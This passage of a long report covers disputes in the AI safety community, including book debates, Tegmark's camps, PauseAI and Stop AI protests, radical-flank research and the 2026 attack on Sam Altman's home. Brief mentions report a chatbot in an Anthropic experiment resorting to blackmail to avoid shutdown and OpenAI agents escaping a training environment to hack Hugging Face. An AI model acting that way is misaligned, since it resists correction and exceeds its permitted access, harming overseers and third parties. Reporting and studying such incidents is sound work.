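Rob Bensinger, who has worked at MIRI for 13 years, defended the point about gradual progress with an analogy in *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. A ruler feels safe because his general receives only one new soldier a day. But the general will still be able to seize power eventually, and his good behaviour while weak is little evidence of what he will do then. The analogy shows that slow growth does not remove the danger, but not that the ruler can do nothing useful in the meantime. The moderates and MIRI disagree most about whether anything useful can be done in that time.

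Shlegeris's *I enjoyed most of IABIED* states this disagreement most precisely. Shlegeris was sympathetic to the claim that everyone would die if someone built superintelligence using today's methods in a world like today's, but he objected that the book's authors often drop those conditions. By the time anyone builds superintelligence, researchers may have spent years working with powerful AI and watching it misbehave. The authors need to show that this experience would not change the outcome, and he thought they barely tried. The omission can make a large difference. If the risk is 95 per cent under today's conditions and 20 per cent under better ones, and the two sets of conditions are equally likely, the overall risk is about 58 per cent, which is terrifying but far from certain.

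Shlegeris still knew of nothing half as good for lay readers and hoped more people would read the book, though he suggested skipping the last part. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz was closer to MIRI, writing in his *Book Review* that he would add "probably" before "dies" and otherwise agreed. Transformer's *Book Review* was more critical, concluding that the book was not the hoped-for masterpiece that would jolt the world into action.

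### What bluntness might cost

William MacAskill, a philosopher who helped found effective altruism, feared that the book would leave readers with a bad strategy. If they believed that only a global ban could save them, they might neglect easier measures, or despair because they thought a ban would never happen. He favoured doing many things at once, including technical research, regulation and ways of slowing AI down at the critical moment. He put the risk of an AI takeover at between 1 and 40 per cent, and had given a range of 1 to 10 per cent on a podcast.

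MacAskill's main example was a conversation with someone who took the risk very seriously and was rich enough to double the money going into AI safety. The person had come to think that "AI safety" simply meant stopping AI, thought that was stupid, and was annoyed to hear about it. MacAskill guessed that Yudkowsky's TIME article was largely to blame, which would mean that one blunt article had cost the field an enormous sum. He did not claim to know whether the authors' campaign did more good or harm overall. Someone replied that a donor who dismissed the idea of stopping could not really be taking the risk seriously.

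Careful wording also caused problems in the same discussion. Bensinger had read MacAskill's short review of the book as more or less telling governments to do nothing. Shlegeris pointed out that MacAskill had called the risk of a takeover "enormously important". Bensinger said the phrase had not stood out to him and might have been a polite description of a 1-in-10,000 risk. He admitted to overconfidence but also blamed MacAskill for being "cagey or spin-y". MacAskill had not meant to hide anything, but he conceded that the review might have lacked a sense of alarm and added that the situation was crazy. Shlegeris had asked AI models to compare the review with Bensinger's summary, and they answered that the summary was unfair. Bensinger still expected most readers to think that MacAskill was fairly relaxed.

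### Tegmark's two camps

In October 2025 Max Tegmark, a physicist who leads the Future of Life Institute, wrote in *Which side of the AI safety community are you in?* that the community had already split into two camps. He described Camp A as people who think superintelligence is inevitable and want their own company or country to build it first, safely, and Camp B as people who think nobody should race to build it. He wrote that Camp A tends to prefer voluntary commitments, while Camp B wants binding safety standards like those for medicines.

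Tegmark used signatures to tell the two camps apart. Both had signed the 2023 statement on extinction risk. A new statement called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it could be done safely and the public strongly supported it. Tegmark offered it to the heads of all the leading US AI companies, and none signed. An employee at one of those companies told him they hadn't signed only because they feared for their career. Tegmark invited others in that position to promise to sign if a certain number of their colleagues did too.

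Supporters thought the division was overdue. One wrote that a single label had been hiding the difference between people trying to prevent superintelligence and people trying to build it. Critics accepted that the disagreement was real but disliked being asked to pick a side. A commenter on Tegmark's post said that anyone who encourages factions on LessWrong should at least admit that doing so harms honest discussion and explain why it is still worth doing.

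The signatures were a poor test of people's views. An OpenAI employee refused to sign because superintelligence has no agreed definition and a ban might drive development into secrecy, but encouraged any colleague who agreed with the statement to sign it. Another reader had signed in 2023 and supported the safety condition, but objected to requiring public approval, since smallpox vaccines and seatbelts were once unpopular. Neither argued for an AI race. MacAskill does not fit either camp well. He supports monitoring computing power and wants to be able to slow AI down later, but he leans slightly towards thinking that faster progress now is good, because it would give society an earlier warning.

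*Plan 1 and Plan 2* offers a friendlier division. Plan 1 is to stop the race through international agreement, and Plan 2 is to make superintelligence go well in case the race continues. A person can work on one and wish the other success. The writer, a pessimist about alignment, believed that far more money went to Plan 2, so even people who preferred it should publicly support Plan 1. The writer feared that Tegmark's question would push sincere researchers closer to colleagues who had talked themselves into racing for the sake of status. One reader doubted that many such sincere researchers existed. Another had met several, and described long conversations in which they followed every step of the case for pessimism but found some unconvincing.

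Someone who reposted Tegmark's article on the EA Forum concluded that most of EA was in Camp A and no longer felt part of the movement. Denkenberger's small poll had found much more support for pausing than for speeding up. The poster replied that no large donors, and nobody from EA's main institutions, had voted in it. That criticism is fair, but it leaves the claim about EA's leaders without evidence either way.

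### Critch on enmity

Andrew Critch, a mathematician who co-founded CFAR, worried about hostility between the people who control AI. In *Promoting enmity and bad vibes around AI safety*, Critch (2026) argued that telling two powerful groups that they hate each other can make it true. Each group then expects less from negotiation and becomes more willing to destroy the other. He did not object to conflict itself, because opponents can still look for a deal. But he thought that even an accurate remark about hatred could do harm, depending on how often, how loudly and to whom people made it.

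Critch's public example was a post in which Yudkowsky told Pete Hegseth, the US secretary of war, that the heads of AI companies would "discard you like used toilet paper" if they could. Critch did not believe they would, and noticed that hardly anyone had asked whether it was wise to say so. He recommended answering such posts mildly, for example by saying that they escalate a conflict instead of resolving it. He expected people to call this tone-policing, and answered that policing involves a threat of punishment, whereas he was only asking people to calm down.

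But people may leave out important facts even when nobody threatens them. A commenter on Critch's post gave the example of Dario Amodei and Sam Altman, whose hostility seemed to go well beyond ordinary competition. Some plans for governing AI assume that the two can cooperate, and if everyone avoids mentioning their hostility, the planners will rely on a false assumption. Another commenter argued that hostility often runs in one direction, and that its targets need to know about it. Critch agreed that such warnings can help, but thought Yudkowsky was stirring up both sides.

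One reader went much further, writing that people who insist on building something likely to destroy humanity "absolutely are enemies". A critic who had downvoted the comment noticed that its score would otherwise have been 18, and was alarmed that so many readers approved. The comment's writer had previously asked whether to call AI developers murderers, and other readers had persuaded them not to. After polite objections, they now also agreed to change a comparison with attempted murder. They stayed in the discussion and kept their opinion of AI companies.

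### Bensinger and Alexander

In April 2026, Bensinger repeated the charge of spin against a much larger group, effective altruists. Replying to a question on X about what they had done wrong on AI risk, he said that besides funding and staffing two leading AI companies, they had spread a habit of calculating how to present their views instead of just stating them. He also accused them of false modesty, because he thought they dismissed inconvenient opinions as overconfident.

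He attributed three ideas to Amodei and "a cluster of Open-Phil-ish people", meaning people around Open Philanthropy:

- Serious scientists should worry only about dangers that they can already see in the data.
- Alignment is under control unless someone proves it impossible, but governments cannot cooperate unless someone proves that they can.
- People who are worried about AI should play down their fears now, so that they have influence later.

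The second idea applies opposite standards of proof to the two problems, and in both cases the result favours carrying on. Bensinger compared this with ordinary engineering, where the builder has to show that a bridge is safe. He suspected that typical scientists in the same position would have stated their fears more openly. The public's first reaction to a frightening technology is often to want it banned, which he thought was more sensible than EA's caution. He argued that society can understand a danger only if the specialists say what they think.

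Alexander replied that the accusation was false. Karnofsky had publicly put his p(doom) at 50 per cent and said that if everyone thought as he did, they would probably pause. Amodei had given a 25 per cent chance of things going "really, really badly" and wished for five or ten more years before human-level AI, though he did not believe China would agree to slow down. Neither had said that every plan except a pause was hopeless, and Alexander thought this was because neither believed it.

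Alexander also criticized MIRI's own record. It had helped DeepMind find investors and, in his view, had got Altman and Elon Musk interested in AI. With a little more strategic thinking, he suggested, MIRI might have foreseen that investors would hear about the enormous power of AI and ignore the warning. He supported trying several desperate plans at once, including a pause, but complained that MIRI and some PauseAI people were sabotaging all the others. Without safety-minded people in the companies, he argued, the race would be between firms with hardly any alignment research. The world might have gained a couple of years, but he considered them worthless because people wake up to the danger only as it gets close. He dismissed those years too quickly, since researchers could also use them to work on alignment, which he clearly values.

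Bensinger conceded his first post had been sloppy. He had worded the three ideas to expose their flaws, and did not expect the people he was criticising to recognise themselves in them. He thought EA had probably reduced the risk from AI overall. But he did not accept Alexander's quotations as a test of candour. Amodei had given his 25 per cent figure on stage, when an interviewer asked for it, and few outsiders would know that "really, really badly" might mean mass death. Bensinger wanted to judge Anthropic by the average of its statements, giving more weight to those it promoted most. He quoted Amodei telling lawmakers about the "abstract and distant nature of long-term risks" even though Amodei expected powerful AI within a few years.

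He denied that MIRI had sped up AI by much, if at all, and asked how criticising Anthropic could sabotage its work. Amodei had also criticised views like MIRI's, calling them "quasi-religious" in an essay, and nobody had accused him of betraying the alliance.

Shlegeris thought both men had misunderstood who believed what. He talks regularly with the researchers who worked on AI risk at Open Philanthropy, and guessed that Bensinger had spent less than 40 hours discussing the subject with them. He thought the first idea was a fair summary of Anthropic's position and the second was a reasonable charge against the company, but that neither described the Open Philanthropy researchers, who had been studying superintelligence for years. They had also never pressed him to hide his fears. He thought Alexander blamed MIRI too much, since most of the people Amodei needed to convince had never heard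 of it. In his view, MIRI attacked EA out of anger, not as part of a plan to sabotage anyone.

Shlegeris believed that Amodei sincerely put the chance of catastrophe from misaligned AI below 5 per cent. If so, the 25 per cent must include other disasters, such as people misusing AI, some of Amodei's mildness is honest, and Bensinger's disagreement with him is partly about the facts. The remark to lawmakers is harder to excuse, because calling a danger distant misleads people who do not know how soon the speaker expects it. The remark is good evidence against Amodei alone, but Bensinger had accused effective altruists "en masse". His claim about Anthropic's average public statement was an impression, since nobody in the exchange had counted the statements.

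The argument did hurt MIRI in one visible way, by making Alexander hesitate to help with its campaign for a pause. He agreed with the campaign in theory, but he expected MIRI to use any support against other safety advocates.

### The EA name and other causes

Some people in the community grew more guarded about their movement as well as their forecasts. *The Soul of EA is in Trouble* describes a "tidal wave" of people who used to call themselves effective altruists and now say only that they work on AI safety, because the FTX collapse damaged the name and a large political alliance is hard to build under the label of a small moral movement. The writer accepts much of this but objects to disparaging EA. Outsiders can easily trace the advocates' ideas about AI back to EA, so an advocate who disparages EA also disparages those ideas.

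The writer was more worried that people would forget why they had chosen AI. EA asks which problem most deserves attention, and 80,000 Hours, its main career-advice organisation, had decided to concentrate on AI. The writer described a lightly fictionalised retreat where only three or four of the 25 people were vegetarian and few had thought much about giving to charity. The writer would once have expected about 70 per cent to be vegetarian. The writer also criticised BlueDot, which runs courses on AI safety, for a summary that covered copyright and faulty self-driving cars before the gravest dangers. Some impressive people had finished the course apparently without learning that existential risk was a concern.

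That last complaint is close to Bensinger's. An organisation that softens its message to attract talented people may recruit people who never heard its real message. Some defenders of the change, however, see it as more honest, because EA groups had long judged their success largely by how many people they moved into AI careers. One reader agreed with much of the essay but rejected vegetarianism as a measure of moral seriousness. Another blamed forecasts that powerful AI will arrive soon, which leave people feeling they have no time to check their assumptions.

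*AI Safety Can’t Afford a Second Cause* argues for a different kind of restraint, in which AI safety advocates campaign on AI laws and treaties, keep quiet in public about everything else, and cultivate supporters in both American parties. If an astronomer warned Congress that an asteroid had a 50 per cent chance of hitting Earth in 2035, then spent her evenings posting about zoning reform, people would wonder whether she believed in the asteroid. The paper argues that climate campaigners failed to show this restraint, and Republicans came to see climate policy as part of a left-wing package.

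By the writer's own account, though, fossil-fuel companies also spent decades and billions making the climate a partisan issue, so silence about zoning might do little to protect AI campaigners. One commenter thought the community should have joined the left long ago, because people with left-wing suspicions of business would have been less willing to work for AI companies. The writer answered that Republicans held power in Washington and that much of the left regards AI as a scam, which makes it a strange partner for people who fear that AI will work too well. Another reader mentioned Richard Stallman, a free-software campaigner who posts about dozens of causes without making anyone doubt that he takes climate change seriously.

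### Paying creators to reach the public

By the spring of 2026, some safety groups were paying popular video-makers to spread their message. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* (2026) reports that videos on the YouTube channel of ControlAI, a British campaign group, had drawn just over 8,000 views in total in 2025 and 2026. A single paid collaboration with a creator drew 1.6 million, and an episode of the science show SciShow that ControlAI sponsored drew 1.8 million.

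The Future of Life Institute had funded 30 media projects since the previous year and planned to spend $100,000 a month. In Berkeley, the Frame Fellowship supported about a dozen experienced creators for eight weeks, on condition that 60 per cent of their work in that time was about AI's effects on society. One had made videos about novels, and others had campaigned on climate change. Over the previous decade, the movement's donors had spent hundreds of millions of dollars, mostly on persuading elite institutions.

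The community was paying to reach an audience but had not settled how frankly to speak to it. Jeffrey Ladish, a former Anthropic security engineer who now runs a research group, told the creators that he introduces himself to strangers in bars and says, "I think we might all die," and that they usually want to hear more. Yet many of the sponsored videos leave out extinction and discuss how fast AI is improving or how existing systems misbehave. Hank Green, who hosts SciShow, said he leaned towards thinking it "silly" that AI would kill everyone.

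Exaggeration also attracts viewers. Drew Spartz, who runs a YouTube channel about AI risk, made a video about an Anthropic experiment in which a chatbot resorted to blackmail to avoid being shut down. The video flopped until he replaced "blackmail" in the title with "murder", using a detail from deep in Anthropic's paper. It then reached 10 million views. The detail was real, but he chose it to attract attention, whereas Soares had recommended that people state their beliefs plainly.

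View counts do not show whether anyone changed their mind. The Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing specialists working on AI safety, found that the public ranked existential risk last among possible worries about AI, behind lost jobs and damage to human relationships. Merve Hickok, who runs a non-profit promoting fairness and accountability in AI, thought that money from both sides was already polarising policymakers and drawing attention away from civil rights.

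## PauseAI, Stop AI and the split over direct action

Other campaigners began trying to reach the public through street protest in 2023, and they soon split over whether to break the law. PauseAI forbids lawbreaking, and two former PauseAI activists founded Stop AI in 2024 largely because of that rule.

### PauseAI's demands and rules

Joep Meindertsma, a software entrepreneur, put his job on hold to start PauseAI in Utrecht in May 2023. PauseAI's *About Us* lists a protest outside Microsoft's lobbying office in Brussels as the group's first public action. The group took its name from the Future of Life Institute's pause letter, and the institute has since become its largest funder, according to *Pause AI and Stop AI* (Goldman, 2026).

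PauseAI wants developers to stop training the most powerful general-purpose AI until they can show that it is safe and it is under democratic control. It proposes an international agency like the one that inspects nuclear sites. Under its proposal, developers could train a general system only if they could guarantee its safety, and release it only if it had no dangerous abilities.

The early protests were small. Elmore, whose PauseAI US is a separate organisation, explained that people who really understand AI safety "tend to not like protesting", as Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* reports. In May 2024 the movement held protests in thirteen countries before an AI summit in Seoul. In San Francisco, some protesters used signs to tell OpenAI's staff to quit.

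Everyone at a PauseAI protest promises to avoid physical and verbal aggression and to treat police and bystanders with respect. The organisation counts damage to property as violence. PauseAI US is stricter and has its volunteers sign an agreement to obey the law. Its organisers consult the authorities and the site's security staff before a protest, turn away signs that show blood or could suggest violence, and assign a volunteer to keep the pavement clear.

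Elmore told WIRED in 2024 that she wanted PauseAI to be "the moderate base" for other groups, according to Slashdot's *How Do You Protest AI Development?*. Meindertsma said only that more disruptive action was not justified at the time, which allowed him to reconsider if the danger grew.

### Why Stop AI broke away

Sam Kirchner, an electrical engineer, first organised protests in San Francisco under the name No AGI. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can match people at most mental tasks. PauseAI US held a lawful protest with him outside OpenAI in February 2024.

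Kirchner met Guido Reichstadter, a longtime activist, through PauseAI. Reichstadter had worked as a jeweller for 20 years and had a degree in physics and mathematics, according to Techdirt's *Radicalized Anti-AI Activist Should Be A Wake Up Call For Doomer Rhetoric*. In 2022 he spent 28 hours atop a bridge in Washington protesting the Supreme Court's abortion ruling. Morgan (2026) writes that he and Kirchner bonded over civil disobedience. They wanted to chain themselves to OpenAI's doors, but PauseAI US would not allow it. "I kicked them out," Elmore told Goldman.

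Stop AI also demands more than PauseAI does, seeking a permanent worldwide ban on AGI and superintelligence. Kirchner argued in KQED's *OpenAI critic arrested for SF protest ahead of activist group's criminal trial* that nobody can prove something smarter than people will stay safe forever. If he is right, a pause that lasts until someone proves AI safe will never end, and the two groups' demands are much the same in practice. PauseAI allows that researchers may find a proof, or at least good enough evidence. Kirchner also thought PauseAI looked radical only to people in the technology industry, and that the general public would accept a complete stop.

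On 22 February 2025, Stop AI members chained and padlocked OpenAI's front door and sat down in front of it. Police told them they could keep protesting from the pavement a few feet away. When they refused, officers cut the chain and cited them. The group welcomed the prosecution as publicity. That November, someone from the defendants' legal team walked on stage during a public interview with Sam Altman and handed him a subpoena. Stop AI told its followers that a jury of ordinary people would hear about the threat of extinction for the first time.

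### The hunger strikes of September 2025

Reichstadter began a hunger strike outside Anthropic's headquarters in San Francisco on 1 September 2025. He called on the company's managers, directors and employees to stop work that he considered reckless. He took only vitamins and electrolytes for 30 days. Morgan writes that Reichstadter had left Stop AI in August after internal disputes, though reports often describe the strike as a Stop AI action. The group later said that it had removed him.

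Within days Michaël Trazzi, a filmmaker and former AI researcher, began a week-long hunger strike outside Google DeepMind's London offices. Others fasted in India. Trazzi had been to a small, brief PauseAI protest and found it frustrating. He told Transformer that a company feels pressure only when protesters come back every day and are "actually being annoying".

A hunger strike is legal and doesn't block anyone's way to work, so it avoids PauseAI's main objection to Stop AI. It also puts nearly all the physical risk on the protester. Climate activists who had fasted in several countries mostly made demands of governments, whereas these strikers addressed Anthropic and DeepMind, neither of which responded. The strikes attracted attention well beyond the technology press. Waite (2025), in *Meet the protesters staging a hunger strike to prevent AI ‘catastrophe’*, covered the London strike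 for the youth culture magazine Dazed.

### The lockdown at OpenAI

In late October 2025, Stop AI elected a new leader, Matthew Hall, known as Yakko. He thought people tended to shut down when they were too frightened, and he wanted a more hopeful message than the group's old chant, "Stop AI or We're All Gonna Die". Kirchner disagreed, and on 16 November he walked out of a planning meeting after an argument about the wording for a demonstration.

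According to Hall, Kirchner demanded access to the group's money that evening and punched him several times in the head when Hall refused. Another organiser, Wynd Kaufmyn, did not see the attack but went with Hall to the hospital. Kirchner apologised the next day. He also said he had given up on nonviolence, and Omni's *Motståndet mot AI växer*, a Swedish summary of a Wall Street Journal article, reports that he told a friend it was too late for nonviolence. Stop AI expelled him, kept him away from the money and told the police it was worried.

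Kirchner was due in court on Friday 21 November, the date Stop AI had advertised for the start of the blockade trial, but he did not appear. Members went to his home in West Oakland and found it unlocked and empty, then warned the police again and contacted security staff at the big AI companies. Just before 11 that morning, the police received an emergency call about a man threatening people near OpenAI's offices. OpenAI told its San Francisco employees to stay inside, and to take off their badges and avoid clothes with the company's logo when they left, according to WIRED's *OpenAI locks down San Francisco offices*.

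There is little evidence of an actual threat. Callers told the police that Kirchner had threatened to "murder people" at several OpenAI offices, and a police radio recording included a report that he might have bought weapons. Yet Stop AI, whose members had made some of the calls, said it was "unaware of any specific threat". A senior member of OpenAI's security team told staff during the lockdown that there was no sign of an active threat. Nobody attacked the offices. Kirchner had taken his bicycle and left his phone and laptop behind, and he was still missing in July 2026. He has never given his side, and most of what is known about that week comes from the people who had just expelled him.

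PauseAI US condemned violence and said it had not worked with Stop AI since that group began. In its own statement, Stop AI disavowed Kirchner's actions, then told him that its members cared about him and that he had not yet "crossed a line you can't come back from". The statement ended with a promise that the group would never pause and would win. A reader on the EA Forum thought this last line badly misjudged on a day when hundreds of people had reason to fear for their safety, and wrote that Kirchner must never work on AI issues again. Gazetteer SF's *A Stop AI activist is standing trial after blockading OpenAI HQ* reports that Kaufmyn was still appealing to Kirchner months later to come back and "fight this together".

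These expulsions enforced a limit on radicalism, the opposite of a purity spiral. PauseAI rejected the activists who wanted to break the law, and then their own organisation, Stop AI, chose a gentler message and expelled Kirchner, who objected to it. This protected both groups, but it could not make Kirchner less dangerous, because each break left him with fewer people able to argue with him. LaSota's circle had also become dangerous after it left the wider community. But being pushed out does not by itself lead to violence, since Reichstadter went through both breaks and has kept to nonviolent protest.

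Time pressure probably contributed. Kirchner believed that superhuman AI was close and would almost certainly kill everyone, including his sister, and he was exasperated by the movement's slow progress. Joseph Miller, who leads PauseAI UK, takes hope from the British campaign against the slave trade, which he considers very quick, though it took twenty years to win an act of Parliament. Someone who expects a catastrophe in five years may think that such a patient campaign would also fail.

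### Marches, disruption and new recruits in 2026

Protests grew in 2026, and the division over direct action spread to Britain. On 28 February, PauseAI marched past the London offices of OpenAI, Meta and Google DeepMind with Pull the Plug, a new group that focuses on the harm AI already does. Intelligibberish's *Anti-AI Protest Movement Grows* (2026) put the turnout at up to 500. The organisers' own account, *One year of PauseAI UK*, gives around 300, which it says was still a record for a protest solely about the risks of AI.

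The two groups had different demands. Pull The Plug's *About Us* says the group is not "anti-AI" and asks the British government to fund citizens' assemblies, in which ordinary people hear from experts and then make binding decisions about the technology. An assembly might decide against a pause. A speaker at the march told the crowd that people with very different worries had all concluded that AI should slow down, and Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’* described early signs of a coalition.

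Some people who work on AI safety dislike that idea. Minh Nguyen, a former climate activist, feared that specialists would be overwhelmed by passionate newcomers who understood the subject poorly, such as those who argue about data centres' water use. Cathy Rogers of Social Change Lab, which studies protest movements, thought critics like these underestimated the public and were sometimes plainly rude about it. PauseAI US accepts supporters whatever their reasons for worrying about AI, provided they agree with its proposed solutions.

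Campaigners planned to march against Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI in San Francisco on 21 March. Stop AI took part in a "Stop the AI Race" protest in the city that month. By then five people jointly led the group, and it was beginning to direct its protests at City Hall. A separate protest outside OpenAI was about military AI and surveillance. Platformer's *Inside the backlash to the AI war machine* described a small crowd with half-formed politics.

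The blockade case reached a jury in 2026, when Kaufmyn, a retired teacher in her late sixties, became the first Stop AI member to stand trial in San Francisco. Stuart Russell, a prominent AI researcher at Berkeley, testified for the defence, and the jurors heard the argument about extinction that Stop AI had wanted to present. They found her guilty on all four counts, including trespass and unlawful assembly, as CBS News' *Jury convicts protester who blocked OpenAI headquarters in San Francisco* reports. The judge dismissed one count over free-speech concerns and sentenced her to 14 days. Custody credits reduced the sentence to seven days, which she began serving on 14 August, according to IBTimes UK's *69-Year-Old AI Protester Jailed After Blocking OpenAI HQ*. David Krueger suggested that people might one day call her the Rosa Parks of AI risk. Kaufmyn said the verdict made her "disappointed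 in humans", according to Gazetteer SF's *Stop AI protestor sentenced to jail, hopes to reconnect with Rafael Mandelman*. About 20 supporters came to her press conference.

Pull the Plug had meanwhile taken up direct action. In September 2026 one of its members climbed on a chair at a London AI conference and gave a speech that received 153,000 likes on Instagram. In October a group of four went to a London hotel where an executive from the chip maker Nvidia was due to address an industry dinner. They unfurled a banner and shouted until staff wrestled them out. These details come from a Guardian report, which Formosa Deportiva republished and Srednja.hr's *Mladi žele stati na kraju umjetnoj inteligenciji* summarises in Croatian. Pull the Plug had about 300 members, some of them from the climate groups Just Stop Oil and Extinction Rebellion, and an anonymous funder who works in the AI industry.

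Maxime Fournes, the head of PauseAI Global, told the Guardian that such tactics were "extremely counterproductive". He expected them to provoke an "immune response" from society and to let AI companies dismiss the whole movement as criminals. His own organisation was growing much faster without them. Volunteer sign-ups doubled to about 100 a week after a group of OpenAI agents escaped from a training environment and hacked Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models. They later reached 681 in the week Jacob Coxon issued a warning as he left Anthropic.

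These are PauseAI's own figures, and a sign-up is only an expression of interest. But sign-ups rose with bad news about AI rather than with any campaign tactic. People who signed up in September may never have heard of Stop AI. Some evidently stayed interested, because about 1,000 people attended a PauseAI rally on 21 November (Mills, 2026, *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI*). Two weeks later, Extinction Rebellion and Pull the Plug led hundreds more through central London.

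### Evidence on radical flanks

Fournes and Trazzi disagree about a question that social scientists have studied in other movements. Rogers told Transformer that a radical flank can help by making a subject more prominent, or do harm by damaging the whole movement's reputation, particularly if it turns violent. Her example of a helpful radical flank is Insulate Britain, whose members blocked major roads to demand better home insulation. The public disliked the tactic and the group itself said it had failed, but Social Change Lab credits it with making insulation a much bigger issue, which helped moderate groups win policy changes. This case is hard to interpret because heating bills were also rising steeply at the time.

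*Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2022) tests this effect in two online experiments with 2,772 people, one about animal rights and the other about the climate. In each experiment, participants read the same description of a moderate group, but the description of a more radical group varied. Support for the moderates rose when the radicals used tactics such as destroying property, because the moderates seemed less extreme by comparison. Radical demands did not drive the effect. If the result carries over to AI, Stop AI's blockades might make PauseAI look more reasonable, but its call for a permanent ban would do little to change how PauseAI looks.

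A survey during a real campaign points the same way. In November 2022, Just Stop Oil activists disrupted traffic on the M25, the motorway around London. *Radical climate protests linked to increases in public support for moderate organizations* (2024), by Ostarek and colleagues, including Rogers, reports a survey of a representative sample of 1,415 British adults before and after the disruption. Support for Friends of the Earth, a long-established environmental group, rose from 50.3 to 52.9 per cent, a difference of about 37 people in the sample. People who had become more aware of Just Stop Oil tended to become more supportive of Friends of the Earth. The study had no comparison group that had missed the protests, so other news that month could have contributed to the rise.

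Radical groups usually lose support themselves. *The Activist's Dilemma* (Feinberg, Willer and Kovacheff, 2020) reports six experiments on causes from animal rights to abortion. People gave less support to movements that blocked highways or vandalised property, and usually less to the cause as well. This is compatible with the other results if the public can tell the groups apart, because a more moderate group can then gain from disruption that would otherwise count against the whole movement.

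AI campaigners have trouble meeting that condition. Half of the British public already supported Friends of the Earth, so people had a familiar moderate group to compare with Just Stop Oil. Few people know PauseAI, and it is easy to confuse with Stop AI. Journalists asked both groups about the April 2026 attack on Altman's home. Elmore expects the confusion to fade as people learn more about the subject. Until then, PauseAI's public condemnations of law-breaking may have strategic as well as moral value, since they help create a contrast that can benefit a moderate group.

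Protest may also bring a larger benefit in AI than in climate politics, because the public ranks extinction low among its worries about AI, whereas most British people had heard about climate change long before activists blocked motorways. But nobody has run these experiments on AI protest. *Go Mobilize*, a study of the European protests against genetically modified crops in the 1990s, noted in 2023 that there was no significant research on whether AI protests work. The climate results also measure sympathy for an organisation, which is still far from securing an international treaty.

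The experiment is a poor guide to the effects of violence against people, because its participants were reading about imaginary or distant events, and real violence changes what politicians and newspapers talk about. Wasow's *Agenda Seeding* (2020) examined Black-led protests in the United States between 1960 and 1972. Counties near nonviolent protests moved towards the Democrats by 1.6 to 2.5 per cent. To estimate the effect of violent protests in 1968, Wasow used rainfall, which keeps people off the streets for reasons unrelated to politics. He concluded that the violence moved white voters towards the Republicans by 1.5 to 7.9 per cent, probably enough to decide that year's presidential election, as public concern shifted from civil rights to law and order.

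An AI company whose staff have been attacked could make the same appeal to order against a movement far smaller than the civil rights movement. Mauro Lubrano, who studies political violence, expects anti-AI violence to become more common if governments ignore demands for accountability. In September 2026 vandals smashed windows at Mila, Bengio's institute in Montreal, and left graffiti about burning data centres.

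## The 2026 attack on Sam Altman's home and the argument about rhetoric

Early on 10 April 2026, someone threw a lit Molotov cocktail at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. It burned the top of a driveway gate and hurt nobody. Later that morning, police arrested Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old Texan, at OpenAI's headquarters. He had written about human extinction and posted on PauseAI's public Discord server. Critics of the AI risk community soon argued that its warnings had led to the attack.

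### The charges against Moreno-Gama

The most detailed account is an FBI agent's sworn statement in *Criminal Complaint* (Villalobos, 2026). It contains only what prosecutors needed to justify an arrest and has not been tested at trial. Villalobos says cameras recorded Moreno-Gama throwing the device at 3:37 a.m. and hitting the glass doors of OpenAI's headquarters with a chair at about 5 a.m. He allegedly told security staff that he had come to burn the place down and kill anyone inside. Officers found incendiary devices, a jug of kerosene, a lighter and a three-part document.

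The first part, "Your Last Warning", lists the names and addresses of AI executives, board members and investors. According to Villalobos, Moreno-Gama wrote in it that he had killed or tried to kill Altman. He added that if he was going to urge others to kill, he must "lead by example and show that I am fully sincere". The second part is about "our impending extinction". The third is a letter telling Altman that if he survives, he should take it as a divine sign to redeem himself. Moreno-Gama had apparently emailed a similar version to people at his former college that day.

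Federal prosecutors charged him with attempting to destroy property with explosives, which carries 5 to 20 years in prison, and with possessing an unregistered firearm, a legal category that includes incendiary devices. He also faces eight state charges, two of them for attempted murder, according to Courthouse News' *Suspect accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's home*. HNGN's *Man Charged With Attempted Arson and Murder After Throwing Incendiary Device* (2026) gives the possible state sentence as 19 years to life. His public defender, Diamond Ward, called the case "a property crime at best", according to Bloomberg Government's *Sam Altman Attacker Had Mental Health Crisis, Defense Says* (2026). He pleaded not guilty to the state charges on 5 May.

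Police also looked for an accomplice. Maxwell (2026), in *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack*, reports that a young woman phoned Moreno-Gama's hotel two days before the attack to ask for a late checkout. He spent that night in Redding, in northern California, and the authorities have not explained why. After his arrest, a housekeeper found a gun in his hotel room. The woman's request is very weak evidence of a conspiracy, and in June police still did not know who she was.

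The latest court news is from 8 July. ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026) reports that Ward said Moreno-Gama had acute psychosis at the time and was now receiving treatment. His diagnosis qualifies him for diversion, which can replace prosecution with treatment, but his lawyers were not pursuing it for now. The judge set a preliminary hearing for 19 August.

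### What he wrote, and where

PauseAI's *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* (2026) says that Moreno-Gama joined its Discord server about two years before the attack and posted 34 messages. None explicitly called for violence, but moderators warned him about one they considered ambiguous. He had no role in the organisation and attended none of its events. PauseAI banned him after the attack. A moderator began deleting his messages, as is usual after a ban, but stopped when colleagues realised that investigators might want them.

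He called himself "Butlerian Jihadist", after the war against thinking machines in the *Dune* novels. eWeek's *Sam Altman Attack Suspect Warned AI Could 'Lead to Human Extinction'* describes his tone hardening over time. He called the development of AI "a race to the grave", and in the months before the attack he wrote, "We are close to midnight, it's time to actually act." People write the same thing when they want others to sign a petition, though in hindsight it sounds like a threat. He also posted on Substack about death, destiny and existential risk, and told a podcast's reporters that AI would probably end the human race.

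His belief in the danger is therefore well documented, but it is much less clear how he came to think that it called for killing somebody. Nobody knows how much PauseAI's language influenced him and how much the views he already held drew him to its server, as Zvi Mowshowitz pointed out in *Political Violence Is Never Acceptable*.

### The shooting on Sunday

Two days after the firebombing, someone in a car fired a gun near Altman's home. The Advocate's *Texas suspect charged in firebombing* reports that police arrested two people on suspicion of negligent discharge of a firearm, an offense that does not require intent to hit a target. Police later released both while the investigation continued. OpenAI said the incident was unrelated to Altman and there was no sign anyone had targeted the house.

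Some commentators nevertheless counted it as a second attack. The Dossier's *AI Doomers Built a Radical Ideology* opens by claiming that someone tried to target Altman "twice in one weekend", and treats both incidents as signs of a new wave of political violence. The known facts link only one attack to fear of AI.

### Condemnation and applause

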